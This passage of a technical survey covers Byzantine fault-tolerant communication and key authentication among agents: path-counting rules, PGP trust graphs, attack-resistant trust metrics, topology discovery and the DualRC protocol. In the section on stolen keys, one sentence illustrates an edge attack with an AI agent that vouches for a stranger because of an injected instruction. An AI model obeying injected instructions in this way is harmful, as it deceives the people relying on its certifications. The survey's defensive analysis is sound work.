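| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

Delivery still needs only f+1 paths when delays are unpredictable, because B can act on the first valid copy whenever it arrives. For a group of agents keeping a common ledger over the internet, signatures therefore reduce the number of paths needed but not the number of agents.

### What happens if agents hold different keys

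The signed-message algorithms assume that all agents already hold the same correct key for each agent, including the compromised ones. Gong and colleagues mention this assumption only briefly, and cite Borcherding for the case in which no central authority distributes the keys. Borcherding's *Levels of Authentication in Distributed Agreement* (1996) examines what happens when each agent hands out its own key. In this model, every pair of agents has a direct link, and each agent must prove that it holds the secret key matching the public key it hands out. A compromised agent therefore can't claim an honest agent's key as its own, but it can give a different key to each recipient.

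Suppose A gives P and Q different keys for checking its signatures. It then sends the amount 200 to P and 100 to Q, signing each message to match the recipient's key. P forwards its message to Q, but the signature doesn't match the key Q has for A. Q can't tell whether A is compromised and handed out two keys, or P is compromised and made up both the message and the signature. P can show Q the key it was given, but P could have generated that key itself. Q has to allow that A may be honest, so it settles on 100, and P settles on 200 for the same reason.

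Borcherding proves that under these conditions, agreement is again impossible if a third of the agents are compromised. Signatures then give no advantage for agreement, even though none has been forged. Agreeing on A's key first doesn't help, because that is the same problem with a key in place of an amount. The agents need either 3f+1 participants or an outside arrangement, such as a server that everyone trusts.

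Agreement takes only 2f+1 agents if a compromised agent can withhold its key from some agents but can't give different agents different keys. In crusader agreement, a weaker goal, an honest agent may conclude that the sender is compromised instead of accepting a value, but no two honest agents accept different values. Borcherding shows that, under the same assumption about keys, two rounds are enough for crusader agreement with any number of compromised agents.

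Delivery from an honest A is unaffected, because an honest agent gives everyone the same key, but only if that key reaches B unaltered. If it has to travel through P or Q, a compromised relay can substitute its own key. B needs certificates to rule this out, and certificates have their own requirements for the number of paths.

Gong and colleagues keep a version of the unsigned procedure and add signatures to it, which gives some protection if authentication fails. The group tolerates more compromised agents when the signatures work, and still tolerates as many as the unsigned procedure does when they fail. A group that already has 3f+1 agents because of unpredictable delays has enough members to use this procedure, but the procedure still relies on deadlines.

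### A valid signature doesn't make a statement true

Besides finding out what A said, B often wants to know something about the world, such as whether a supplier has shipped an order, and asks several agents that have looked into it. Signatures show B which agent made each report, but a compromised agent can sign a false report.

Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?*, calculate how much B can still learn. Their paper is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check the proof. In their model, one of two hypotheses is true, for example "shipped" (0) or "not shipped" (1). Each agent makes T noisy observations, then all agents exchange signed messages over a known network. B is honest, but up to f others are compromised. As T grows, B's worst-case probability of error falls roughly like e^(−TE), and Mallick and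 Chebolu ask how large the rate E can be.

Two explanations may fit everything B has received. In one, hypothesis 0 is true and the agents in a set F₀ are compromised. In the other, hypothesis 1 is true and the agents in a set F₁ are compromised. Each set has at most f members. B can rely only on observations that can reach it from agents that are honest under both explanations.

To find those agents, one first deletes every agent that belongs to both F₀ and F₁, because it could suppress messages under either explanation. Next, one deletes every link between an agent that is only in F₀ and one that is only in F₁. One end of such a link is compromised under each explanation, so the messages that cross it could be fake in both cases. Of the agents still connected to B, including B itself, those in neither F₀ nor F₁ form the set S(F₀, F₁). The theorem states that the best possible rate is

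E* = min C(S(F₀, F₁)), over all F₀ and F₁ with at most f members each and without B.

C(S) is the Chernoff information of the agents in S, which is the best learning rate anyone could achieve with all their true observations. B's best learning rate is the one it could achieve with the honest evidence left under the most confusing pair of explanations.

If every agent has a link to every other, the most confusing pair consists of two separate sets of f agents, and B loses up to 2f sources. Suppose f = 1 and B is in a fully linked group with A, P, Q and R. P's observations suggest that the order has not been shipped, and Q's suggest that it has. Either P or Q is lying, but B can't tell which, so it can't rely on either. B has lost two sources because of one compromised agent, which leaves A, R and B itself.

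If each observation is independent and right 80% of the time, each one multiplies the bound on B's error by 2√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8. With ten observations per agent and no compromised agents, B's error would be at most 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.001%. With f = 1, three sources remain, and Mallick and Chebolu's bound is 5 × 0.8³⁰, or about 0.6%. The 5 is the number of possible sets of compromised agents, since either none is compromised or any one of the other four is. With f = 2, B can lose all four of the others and be left with only its own observations.

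Signatures reduce the number of paths that a report needs, but not the number of independent witnesses. If B has made no useful observations itself, it needs at least 2f+1 other informed agents in a fully linked network, because with only 2f, two groups of f could each support a different story. An unsigned message needs 2f+1 paths for a similar reason.

In networks with missing links, it also matters where the well-informed agents are. Mallick and Chebolu give an example with f = 1 in which the target and two neighbours, a and b, form a triangle, and three more agents form a chain that begins at a. Three of the six agents are well informed, with observations worth 8 each, and the other three have observations worth 1 each. If b is one of the well-informed agents, the best rate is 9. If all three are in the chain, the best rate falls to 2, because agent a, if compromised, can cut them all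 off from the target. The links are the same in both cases, so counting paths cannot distinguish them.

The theorem assumes that the agents' observations are independent given the true hypothesis. Two agents that read the same web page violate this assumption, even if both are honest and sign their reports correctly. The theorem also assumes a known limit on delays and puts no limit on message size or computing time. In the procedure that achieves the best rate, for n−1 rounds each agent signs and forwards everything it has received, so the messages can become very large.

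## 1996 to 1999: Counting the trust paths behind a key

Signed messages need only f+1 paths, but the receiver must already have the sender's correct public key. If A has to learn B's key from other agents' certificates, a compromised agent can sign a false one. In the late 1990s, several researchers worked out how many separate trust paths A then needs. Much of their work concerned PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an email encryption program whose users certify one another's keys, so the certificates form a large trust graph with no central authority.

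### Why f+1 agreeing paths rule out a forgery

Suppose A knows the keys of P, Q and R, and each of the three can certify B's key. If P is compromised, it can generate a key and certify it as B's. The certificate passes A's signature check because P did sign it. The signature only stops other agents from altering P's claim. A compromised certifier can therefore lie about B's key, just as a relay of unsigned messages can lie about what it received.

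If every certifier on a longer trust path is honest, each certificate gives the right key for the next certifier, and the last one gives the right key for B. A path that ends in a false key must therefore contain at least one compromised certifier. Disjoint paths share no certifiers, so if f+1 of them end in the same false key, at least f+1 certifiers are compromised. If at most f agents are compromised, a key on which f+1 disjoint paths agree must be genuine. *Path Independence for Authentication in Large-Scale Systems* (Reiter and Stubblebine, 1997) gives the rule in this form.

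A compromised P can also invent certifiers X, Y and Z, generate and certify their keys, and use those keys to certify a false key for B. A then finds three trust paths to the false key. But they all pass through P, because no honest agent has certified X, Y or Z, so they count as one. A therefore has to compare the paths along their whole length rather than just count the certificates on B's key.

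The rule also depends on honest certifiers checking what they sign. If Q certifies X's key without checking who controls it, A may find one false path through P and Y and another through Q and X. A careless certifier must therefore count towards f, even if it is honest.

### Withheld certificates and the choice of threshold

If the trust graph contains only f+1 disjoint paths to B's key, A can't accept a false key, but it may not accept the genuine one either. P might refuse to certify B, or certify a different key. A would then have at most f paths that agree. To be sure of getting the genuine key, A needs 2f+1 disjoint paths, so that f+1 remain even if f fail.

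No rule can work with only 2f, for the same reason as with unsigned messages. If every trust path from A to B goes through a cut of 2f certifiers, a compromised half can certify a false key for B, along with invented copies of any certifiers between the cut and B. A may see the same certificates whichever half is compromised.

In *Trust and Security: A New Look at the Byzantine Generals Problem*, Burmester, Desmedt and Kabatianskii (1998) stated that any two parties can communicate securely if 2f+1 disjoint trust paths join every pair of parties and at most f parties are compromised. A party that knows the whole trust graph can decide on a key by majority vote over the paths. Wang and Desmedt remark that the protocols may have to be completely different if nobody knows the graph.

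A can set its acceptance threshold q higher or lower than a majority. If d disjoint paths lead to B's key, forging a key takes at least q compromised certifiers, one on each path that A requires. Blocking the genuine key takes d−q+1, because that many failures leave only q−1 paths. For d = 5, the choices are:

| Acceptance threshold q | Compromised certifiers needed to forge a key (q) | Compromised certifiers needed to block the genuine key (d−q+1) | Compromised certifiers tolerated without either (f) |
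|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The majority threshold, q = 3, tolerates the most compromised certifiers if forging and blocking are equally bad. An agent that makes payments on B's orders might prefer q = 4, since a delayed payment usually costs less than one to an impostor. With q = 2, two compromised certifiers can meet the threshold with a false key while three honest ones support the genuine key. A then has two acceptable keys for B, so it can at least detect that something is wrong.

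Fritz and Pâris's *Maille Authentication* describes the same trade-off in a peer-to-peer system where each participant asks its peers for a key. A higher threshold makes it harder to pass off a false key, but it also lets fewer rogue participants prevent authentication altogether. Similarly, in COCA, a certification service that requires several servers to contribute to each certificate, raising the number required means that fewer server failures can stop the service.

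### Combining trust paths and message paths

A needs the larger number of paths only while learning B's key. With f = 2, A needs five disjoint trust paths to establish the key, and after that three disjoint message paths are enough for B's signed messages. Without signatures, A would need five disjoint message paths for every message.

The certificates also have to reach A. Since they are signed, f+1 message paths are enough for them too. B can collect them in advance and send them with its first message, so the certifiers don't need links to A or B at that point. In the network where A and B can reach each other only through P, Q and R, unsigned messages tolerate only one compromised relay. If five certifiers elsewhere have certified B's key and A's operator has installed their five keys by hand, the same three message paths tolerate two compromised agents.

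The limit f applies to certifiers and relays taken together. If P does both jobs and is compromised, A loses a trust path and a message path at once. This does no harm, because both counts already allow for f losses.

The smaller count applies only while B's key stays secret. If a thief copies the key, B can't use it to certify a new one, since the thief could do the same. A then has to use the 2f+1 trust paths again to verify B's new key. The limit f must also cover every certifier compromised by the time A checks the key, including those that were honest when they certified B, because they can now sign a second, false certificate.

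### Shared secrets in place of links

An attacker with unlimited computing power could break public-key signatures. Two agents that share a long enough secret can still authenticate their messages by adding codes that only someone with the secret can compute. Unlike a signature, such a code proves nothing to a third agent, because either holder of the secret could have made it.

In *Reliable communication over partially authenticated networks* (1999), Beimel and Franklin studied networks where only some pairs of agents share a secret. They used two graphs, the communication graph and an authentication graph that has an edge for each pair with a shared secret. For every pair of agents to communicate reliably, the communication graph must have a vertex connectivity of at least f+1, and the union of the two graphs must have a vertex connectivity of at least 2f+1.

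The conditions are sufficient because a shared secret can replace a link. If P and Q share a secret but have no link, P sends its message with a code over f+1 disjoint message paths. At least one copy arrives unaltered, and Q recognises it by the code. The agents can therefore treat every edge of the combined graph as a link and use Dolev's procedure for unsigned messages, which requires 2f+1 disjoint paths.

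Both conditions are also necessary. If the communication graph has a cut of f agents, those agents can block every message that crosses it. If the combined graph has a cut of 2f agents, the two sides have no direct link or shared secret between them. Half of the cut can then again act as if the far side had sent a different message, and the receiver can't tell which half is lying.

The network of A, P, Q, R and B has a vertex connectivity of two, so with f = 1 it meets the first condition, but its links alone don't meet the second. P and R, for example, can reach each other only through A or B. Adding links from P to Q and from Q to R would raise the connectivity to three, and a shared secret for each of these pairs has the same effect. P can then send its message to R through A, through B, and through Q, although P and Q still have to exchange their authenticated copies through A and B.

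Beimel and Malka (2005) point out in *Efficient reliable communication over partially authenticated networks* that keys can replace costly channels. They consider the case where only one particular sender has to reach one particular receiver. Two relays that share a secret may then have fewer than f+1 message paths between them, so the agents can't always use the secret as a link. Beimel and Franklin's protocol takes n^O(n) rounds in this case, even if only one of the n agents is compromised. Beimel and Malka reduced this to (n/f)^O(f), which is polynomial in n for fixed f.

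In another mixed case, some agents in a network can sign messages and others can't. *Reliable Communication in Hybrid Authentication and Trust Models* proposes a protocol for such networks, DualRC, in which messages carry their routes and any available signatures. It also allows for trusted agents, which the designers assume always follow the protocol. A receiver can ignore trusted agents when it compares routes, so two paths that share only a trusted agent still count as disjoint. Titu (2025), who first implemented DualRC in a Delft thesis, found that signatures help considerably even when only part of the network uses them.

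### Finding disjoint paths in a large trust graph

Reiter and Stubblebine wanted to limit the length of trust paths as well as count them. The f+1 rule holds for paths of any length, but an operator rarely knows f, and a longer path is more likely to include a compromised agent. If each certifier independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, a path with two certifiers has no compromised certifiers about 90% of the time, and a path with eight only about 66%.

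If A limits the length of trust paths, it may have no two disjoint paths even though no single certifier can deceive it. Suppose a trust path runs from A through P, Q and R to B, and each of the three has a detour around it through two other certifiers. If A allows at most four certifiers on a path, a path can include one detour but not two. This leaves four permitted paths, the direct one and three with one detour each. Any two of them share P, Q or R, so no two are disjoint, but no certifier is on all four.

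Reiter and Stubblebine call a set of paths k-connective if breaking all of them requires removing at least k certifiers. The four paths in the example are 2-connective. If all four lead to the same key for B, a single compromised certifier can't have forged it, because at least one path avoids that certifier. Without the length limit, A could use two disjoint paths, one combining the detours around P and R and the other taking the detour around Q. Menger's theorem guarantees that when paths can have any length, the maximum number of disjoint paths equals the minimum number of certifiers whose removal breaks every path.

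The limit also makes the search much harder. Without one, standard maximum-flow algorithms quickly find the largest set of disjoint paths. With a limit of four or more certifiers, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph. A user can easily check that two paths are disjoint, but confirming that a set of paths is k-connective may take impractically long.

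No fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of paths of the maximum either, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. Suppose a fast algorithm never missed more than three paths. One could run it on a single graph made of four copies of the trust graph that share only A and B. It would miss at most three paths in total, so it would find the maximum in at least one copy and solve the original problem exactly. The same argument works for any fixed number of missed paths.

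Reiter and Stubblebine therefore used simple methods that tend to work well. Their preferred method looks for a path whose certifiers have few certificates connecting them to other agents, since such a path probably crosses few others. It then removes those certifiers from the graph and repeats the search. The method may miss paths but never reports more disjoint paths than exist, so its errors can make A reject a genuine key but not accept a false one.

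The method was tested on certificates from the PGP key server at MIT, which held 13,896 certificates linking 7,529 keys in November 1995. Exact counts for the whole graph would have taken too long, so the tests used random samples of the certificates. When the method undercounted, it usually missed only one path. Most pairs of keys in the samples had at most one path between them, although sampling the certificates must have reduced the number of paths.

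In July 1996, Reiter and Stubblebine put their methods online as PathServer. PGP already let users mark other people's keys as "completely" or "marginally" trusted and set how many signatures of each kind a new key needed, but it could not search for independent paths. PathServer users entered their own key, the key they wanted to check and a maximum path length, and it displayed disjoint or connective paths between the two keys. It ran more than 2,000 searches in about four months, which shows some interest but doesn't measure how often a search changed a user's decision.

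Fritz and Pâris criticise PathServer as a single point of failure, because users have to trust one server for the key. This criticism seems too harsh about forgery, because users can fetch the certificates on disjoint paths from any other PGP database and check them with their own software, which is far easier than finding the paths. But a compromised PathServer could leave out paths and so make a well-certified key look doubtful. It could also exaggerate the connectivity of a set of paths, which users can't easily check.

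### Stolen keys and tricked certifiers

Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, compared rules for accepting keys by how many certifiers an attacker must subvert to get a false key accepted. They distinguished binding certificates, in which the signer confirms that a key belongs to a certain name, from delegation certificates, in which the signer vouches for the holder of a key as a reliable certifier.

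In a node attack, the attacker has stolen a certifier's secret key and can sign certificates of both kinds. In an edge attack, the attacker only tricks the holder of a key into signing a delegation certificate for an untrustworthy key. An AI agent that vouches for a stranger because of an injected instruction would be the victim of an edge attack.

Levien and Aiken assume that every key has exactly d certifiers. One of the rules they compare is a simplified version of a proposal by the cryptographer Ueli Maurer. It assigns each certificate a probability of being sound and calculates the chance that at least one path of sound certificates leads to the key.

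| Rule for accepting a key | Stolen keys needed (node attack) | Tricked key holders needed (edge attack) | False delegation certificates needed (edge attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maurer, simplified | 1 | 1 | d |
| Reiter and Stubblebine, disjoint paths | d | d | d |
| Maximum flow, tuned against node attacks | d | d | d |
| Maximum flow, tuned against edge attacks | d | αd² | αd² |

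Maurer's rule fails against a single stolen key because paths that share no certificate can still all pass through one certifier. The factor α, usually between 0.5 and 1, accounts for overlap among the certifiers of B's certifiers.

No rule can do better than the last row, because d stolen keys are always enough. Suppose that most users accept B's key and that an attacker has stolen the keys of all d of its certifiers. The attacker suppresses the genuine key and its certificates, then signs the same d certificates for a false key. The new trust graph has the same shape as the old one, with the false key in place of the genuine one. A rule that depends only on the graph's shape treats both keys the same way, so everyone who accepted the genuine key will accept the false one.

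Levien and Aiken devised the maximum-flow rules themselves. These rules treat trust as a quantity that flows from A through the certifiers to B's key. Each certifier can pass on only a limited amount, its capacity, and A accepts the key if a total of 1 arrives. If B's key has three certifiers with a capacity of 1/3 each, all three must pass on their full amount.

If all capacities were equal, this would amount to counting disjoint paths. A user who knows only two keys directly has at most two disjoint paths to any other key, however many certifiers that key has. Levien and Aiken therefore give the keys that A knows directly a higher capacity, 1/2 in this example, so that a total of 1 can still reach B's three certifiers. An attacker who steals two keys then succeeds only if they are the two that A knows directly, and those two keys would usually not work against a user who directly knows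 different ones.

An attacker who steals m keys, with m less than d, can deceive at most m × d users. If there are 10,000 keys and d is 10, an attacker with nine stolen keys can deceive at most 90 users, or 0.9%. This guarantee is weaker than that of the f+1 rule, which protects every user. It also depends on users starting from different keys. If an operator installs the same two starting keys in every agent, an attacker who steals both can deceive them all. Assuming exactly d certifiers per key excludes this case, because only d agents can then know any one key directly.

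To resist edge attacks, Levien and Aiken keep a capacity of 1/d for B's own certifiers but reduce it to 1/(αd²) for certifiers in the middle of the graph. A tricked holder can only certify a key that the attacker then uses to certify the false key, so each tricked holder contributes only 1/(αd²). With d = 10 and α = 0.5, an attacker needs 10 stolen keys or 50 tricked holders.

All these figures cover only forgery. A rule that requires support from all d certifiers corresponds to the last row of the earlier threshold table, where a single certifier can block the genuine key by withholding its certificate. To also tolerate f withheld certificates, an operator has to accept f+1 paths out of 2f+1, and f+1 stolen keys are then enough for a forgery.

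Levien and Aiken also doubt that a length limit helps if users want to accept most genuine keys. With the limit, users find fewer disjoint paths, so they have to lower their threshold, and an attacker needs fewer stolen keys. Levien and Aiken concede that a limit may help someone who accepts only a few keys.

### How many paths real PGP keyrings contained

No rule can protect a key that has only one certifier. Levien and Aiken report that about 35% of the keys in PGP's strongly connected part, where a trust path leads from every key to every other, had only one. Users therefore had to either reject a large share of the keys or accept that one stolen key could allow a forgery.

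Jiang, Reeves and Ning later measured four strongly connected PGP keyrings in *Certificate Recommendations to Improve the Robustness of Webs of Trust*. For each number n of malicious users, they calculated what share of the keys users could reach were provably genuine. Proving a key genuine takes n+1 disjoint paths, unless the user has certified it directly.

| Keys | Certificates | Average certificates per key | Share of keys provably genuine |
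|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 208 | 8.3 | Fairly high |
| 105 | 245 | 2.3 | Very low with two or more malicious users |
| 588 | 5,237 | 8.9 | Better, but low with more than five malicious users |
| 1,226 | 8,779 | 7.2 | Very low with two or more malicious users |

The largest keyring averaged more than seven certificates per key, yet two malicious users could cast doubt on most of its keys. The certificates were probably concentrated on a minority of well-known keys, so the average is a poor guide to how many disjoint paths lead to a typical key.

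Protection against forgery by two malicious users requires three disjoint paths. If malicious users may also withhold certificates, the 2f+1 rule applies, and three paths tolerate only one such user. In two of the four keyrings, few keys would have met even the three-path requirement.

Jiang and colleagues then tried to fix this by adding as few certificates as possible. Their method first adds certificates between the keys that have issued or received the fewest, and then between pairs that still have too few disjoint paths. In the two larger keyrings, less than 10% more certificates would have made every key provably genuine with up to three malicious users. The method never needed more than 0.7% above the theoretical minimum number of certificates.

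They also found that users could revoke many existing certificates without losing protection. They conclude that keyrings of the same size could tolerate almost ten malicious users if the certificates were chosen differently. This seems too optimistic, because every key needs at least n+1 certifiers to tolerate n malicious users. At most, 8,779 certificates can protect 1,226 keys against six malicious users, and 5,237 can protect 588 keys against seven. Still, the same number of certificates could have given far more protection than it did.

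This kind of repair requires people to certify keys that a program picks for them. Jiang and colleagues simulated users who would certify only the people on a personal list. Almost every key remained provably genuine until malicious users outnumbered the names on the shortest list. Beyond that point, the share of provably genuine keys fell steadily.

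## 1998 to 2024: Finding enough paths when no agent knows the whole graph

An agent needs to know the trust graph to count disjoint trust paths. PGP users could search the certificates on a public key server, but an agent that joins an open network may start with only the few keys its operator installed. It has to ask other agents which keys they have certified, and compromised agents can present certificates for agents that don't exist or deny certificates they have issued.

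*Secure Communication in an Unknown Network with Byzantine Faults* (Burmester and Desmedt, 1998) showed that agents can communicate securely over a sufficiently connected trust graph if one honest agent knows the whole graph. *Secure Communication in an Unknown Network Using Certificates* (Burmester and Desmedt, 1999) dropped that condition and described how an agent that knows only its neighbours can reconstruct almost the whole trust graph, even if the attacker knows the graph from the start.

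### How to recognise an invented agent

Every trust path to an agent invented by a compromised certifier passes through that certifier, however many agents it invents. Burmester and Desmedt's lemma extends this to at most f compromised agents. On any trust path from A to an invented agent, the agent just before the first invented one must be compromised, because honest agents certify only agents that exist. At most f vertex-disjoint trust paths can therefore lead from A to any invented agent. If the trust graph has a connectivity of at least 2f+1, more than f vertex-disjoint paths lead to every real agent, whatever the compromised agents deny, so A can tell real agents from invented ones by counting vertex-disjoint paths. Burmester and Desmedt point out that the lemma fails if honest agents certify a second name for a compromised agent.

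### Collecting certificates one at a time

In the simplest plan, A asks every agent for a signed list of all the certificates it has issued, then deletes the agents with too few paths. But A can't tell when the answers are complete. If ten of 100 agents are compromised and each sends lists for a million invented agents, A has to process ten million lists, of which only about 90 come from honest agents. A's work grows with the attacker's computing power.

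Burmester and Desmedt limit this by having each agent give all its neighbours equal time, so a compromised neighbour that claims to speak for thousands of agents still gets only one turn in each round. A's query spreads by flooding, which means that each agent passes it to all its neighbours. In their model, the two parties to a certificate also have a reliable channel between them, which may consist of several message paths. A message waits for at most n turns at each agent and crosses at most n links, where n is the number of real agents. An honest agent's message therefore reaches any other honest agent within n² time units, where one unit is the longest delay on a link.

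Each agent also answers a query with only one of the certificates it has issued, plus a signed note of whether it has more to send. A adds a certificate to its graph only if it already has a chain of certificates to the signer, because otherwise it can't check the signature. Even one certificate could contain an endlessly long name, so agents send certificates packet by packet, and A ignores each certificate until its last packet arrives.

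### When to stop asking

A compromised agent may never finish sending certificates, since it can always invent another, so A needs a way to tell when every real agent is already in its graph. A adds a dummy vertex and connects it to every agent that still has certificates to send. It then uses a maximum-flow algorithm to count the disjoint paths from itself to the dummy. If there are more than f, A sends another query; otherwise, it stops.

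For example, let f be 1, and suppose A knows the keys of P, Q and R, which have all certified B but haven't yet sent A those certificates. All three are connected to the dummy, so A finds three disjoint paths and keeps asking. If R is compromised and pretends to have finished, P and Q still provide two paths, which is more than f. If R instead keeps sending, along with agents it has invented, then once P and Q have finished, every path to the dummy runs through R, so A finds only one path and stops.

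The test never stops while a real agent is still missing. At least f+1 disjoint trust paths lead to that agent through only honest certifiers. On each path, the agent just before the first missing certificate is honest and hasn't sent it yet, so it is connected to the dummy. Compromised agents can't keep A asking forever, because once the honest agents have finished, every path to the dummy runs through one of at most f compromised agents.

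A then requests any certificates it lacks from the agents that are still sending. It stops asking an agent as soon as that agent names one not in the graph, because all the real agents are in the graph by now and any new one must be invented. Finally, A counts the disjoint paths to each agent in the graph and deletes the agents with f or fewer.

### Why denied certificates raise the requirement to about 5f/2+1

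This procedure removes invented agents, but it can't recover certificates that compromised agents deny. Suppose f = 2 and A has the usual 2f+1 = 5 disjoint trust paths to B. One path runs through P and then Q, both compromised. Each of the other four runs through a single honest agent, R, S, T or X. P has also certified R, and S has certified Q.

If P denies having certified Q, only four disjoint paths remain. When A looks for four, it may find A–P–R–B, A–S–Q–B, A–T–B and A–X–B. The compromised agents P and Q are on the first and second paths, so they control two of the four. Burmester and Desmedt propose that A send messages over the paths it has found and that the receiver take a majority vote, which may end in a tie here. A set of four entirely honest paths also exists, but they note that such a set may be hard to find in general.

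A denial of this kind breaks only paths that contain at least two compromised agents. Since disjoint paths share no agents, f compromised agents can break at most f/2 of them. To be sure of having 2f+1 disjoint paths afterwards, A needs 5f/2+1 at the start, rounded down if f is odd because the one compromised agent left over can't break a path alone. The requirement is then 3 paths for f = 1, 6 for f = 2, 8 for f = 3 and 11 for f = 4. A compromised agent can also deny a certificate that it issued to an honest agent, but this only removes paths that it could already corrupt.

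The extra f/2 paths are needed for the majority vote, not for learning a key. In the example, A has collected a certificate for B's genuine key from each of R, S, T and X, while at most two disjoint paths can support a false key. If A accepts any key on which f+1 disjoint paths agree, here three, it gets the right one. This works whenever the connectivity is at least 2f+1, because removing f compromised agents leaves f+1 disjoint paths whose certifiers deny nothing. The stopping test also relies only on those f+1 honest paths.

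### What the procedure costs

Burmester and Desmedt prove that A finishes within the order of n⁴ time units. By then it may have received reports of up to about n⁴ invented agents. One maximum-flow calculation on a graph of that size takes up to n⁶ steps, and A may have to repeat it n⁴ times, so the whole computation can take on the order of n¹⁰ steps.

If each link takes at most a tenth of a second, ten agents need about 17 minutes for the messages, ignoring constant factors. The computation takes another ten seconds on a machine that does a billion steps per second. For 100 agents, the same formulas give nearly four months of messages and more than 3,000 years of computing. The actual times may be much shorter, since messages rarely have to cross n links, but an attacker has a strong incentive to lengthen them. The proof shows that A's work depends only on the number of real agents, not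 on the attacker's computing power, but the method is practical only for very small groups.

An operator who can give every agent a fixed list of members avoids most of this work, because A can then ignore any name that isn't on the list.

### Other methods that need only 2f+1

Dolev's 1981 procedure for unsigned messages already worked for agents that don't know the graph, and it needs a connectivity of only 2f+1. But the sender's message has to spread along every route, and the number of routes grows very quickly with the number of agents. In a fully linked group of ten agents, 109,601 routes connect any two of them.

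In *Discovering Network Topology in the Presence of Byzantine Faults*, Nesterenko and Tixeuil show how agents can map the communication graph without cryptography, and prove that this requires a connectivity of more than 2f. A weaker goal, that either the agents find the whole graph or at least one of them notices a fault, requires a connectivity of more than f. The number of messages their algorithms send grows as a low power of the network's size. The agents don't need to know how many others there are, and unlike Burmester and Desmedt's procedure, the algorithms don't need a limit on delays.

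Knowing the links in a network doesn't give A anybody's public key. Subramanian, Katz and colleagues (2005), in *Reliable broadcast in unknown fixed-identity networks*, wanted to distribute keys in a network with no central authority. They point out that earlier work on agreement didn't cover this case because it assumed a known graph, direct links between all pairs or an existing way of distributing keys. The drawback of their solution, as Zhu and Zhou (2006) observe in *Finding Compact Reliable Broadcast in Unknown Fixed-Identity Networks*, is that the signatures attached to a message grow in proportion to the number of links it crosses.

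These results all assume a limit on the total number of compromised agents. Under that assumption, a connectivity of 2f+1 is still enough to deliver a message, though an agent that doesn't know the graph may need far more time or messages. Other researchers instead limit the number of compromised neighbours each agent may have, or specify which groups of agents might be compromised together. In *Reliable Broadcast with Respect to Topology Knowledge*, Pagourtzis, Panagiotakos and Sakavalas (2014) study both models and find that how much an agent knows about the graph affects which networks can deliver messages reliably at all.

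### Networks where only some agents can sign

DualRC, the protocol for networks where only some agents can sign, also works without a map. Its agents know their neighbours and the size of the network, but not its links. *Reliable Communication in Hybrid Authentication and Trust Models* compares it with the two classical protocols that it combines:

| Protocol | How a receiver authenticates a message | Connectivity needed without trusted agents | Number of messages |
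|---|---|---|---|
| DolevU | f+1 disjoint routes | 2f+1 | Up to the order of n! |
| SigFlood | The sender's signature | f+1 | At most two per link |
| DualRC | Routes, signatures or both | Depends on which agents can sign | Depends on the network |

DolevU is the version of Dolev's procedure for unknown graphs. Later researchers reduced its message traffic in practice by letting an agent that has accepted a message pass it on with an empty route, as if the agent were the original sender. Its neighbours then no longer need all the routes by which the message reached the agent, and the agent can stop forwarding them.

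Trusted agents reduce the number of paths needed. The paper's first example is a network of nine agents that don't sign, with f = 1. Agents 4, 5 and 6 are trusted and form a chain between agent 1 and agent 9. Agent 4 accepts agent 1's message either directly from agent 1 or after matching copies arrive through agents 2 and 3. It vouches for the message to agent 5, which vouches for it to agent 6, and agent 9 accepts it from agent 6. An unbroken chain of trusted agents works like a direct link. DolevU alone fails in this network. But if agent 5 were compromised, agent 6 would accept a forgery from it and vouch for that forgery to agent 9. An operator who wrongly labels one agent as trusted loses the guarantee, even if f is set correctly.

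No single path count describes a mixed network, so the paper gives a test. For a given sender A, the test builds up a set of agents that are certain to accept A's messages. The set starts with A alone, and another agent joins if any one of these conditions holds:

- It has a direct link to A.
- At least 2f+1 disjoint paths lead to it from agents already in the set.
- Both it and A can use signatures, and f+1 disjoint paths join them.
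- It can use signatures, and f+1 disjoint paths lead to it from a trusted agent in the set that can sign.

Paths that share only trusted agents count as disjoint here. The test repeats these checks until the set stops growing. If the set then includes every agent, A's messages reach everyone. An operator has to run the test for each possible sender, which takes on the order of n⁵ steps, or about ten billion for 100 agents.

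A second example, with ten agents and again f = 1, shows why signatures have to pass even through agents that can't read them. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 7 can't use signatures, and the others can. Agent 7 is trusted and agent 8 is compromised. Agent 10 receives its messages through agents 8 and 9. Agent 1 sends a message for agent 10 to agents 2 and 3, which pass it to agent 7. Agent 7 accepts it because matching copies arrive by two disjoint routes, then forwards it to agents 8 and 9. Agent 8 drops it, while agent 9 accepts it and passes it on. Agent 10 therefore receives the message from only one untrusted agent, but needs it from two to accept it.

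Meanwhile, agents 4, 5 and 6 have also signed the message, and their signatures reach agent 7. If agent 7 discards these signatures because it already has the message, agent 10 never accepts the message. If agent 7 forwards them, agent 9 relays them to agent 10, which needs only two of the three because at most one signer can be compromised. Agents in DualRC therefore keep forwarding signatures after they accept a message.

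None of the four conditions seems to cover agent 10 in this example. At most two disjoint paths lead to it, and neither the sender nor the trusted agent can sign. The test may therefore reject some networks in which DualRC would work.

Some agents may also run on machines with a secure enclave, a part of the processor whose programs the rest of the machine can't alter. In DualRC, an enclave can check the sender's signature, or f+1 signed disjoint routes, and then issue its own signature, which other agents can accept in place of that evidence. The enclave doesn't reduce the number of paths needed, because it sends messages through its host machine, and a compromised host can block them.

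### Testing whether f agents could cut the network

Agents may also want to check that their network is connected well enough before they rely on it. *Partition Detection in Byzantine Networks* (Bromberg, Decouchant and colleagues, 2024) presents NECTAR, an algorithm in which agents map their links and calculate the network's vertex connectivity. Sending everyone a test message isn't enough, because a compromised relay can forward the test and drop later messages. If the connectivity is f or less, some set of f compromised agents could cut honest agents off from each other.

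The network of A, P, Q, R and B has a connectivity of two. It passes the test with f = 1 but fails with f = 2, because A and B together could isolate P, Q and R. It fails even if the compromised agents are P and R, which would leave A, Q and B able to communicate, because the agents don't know which of them are compromised and have to allow for the worst case.

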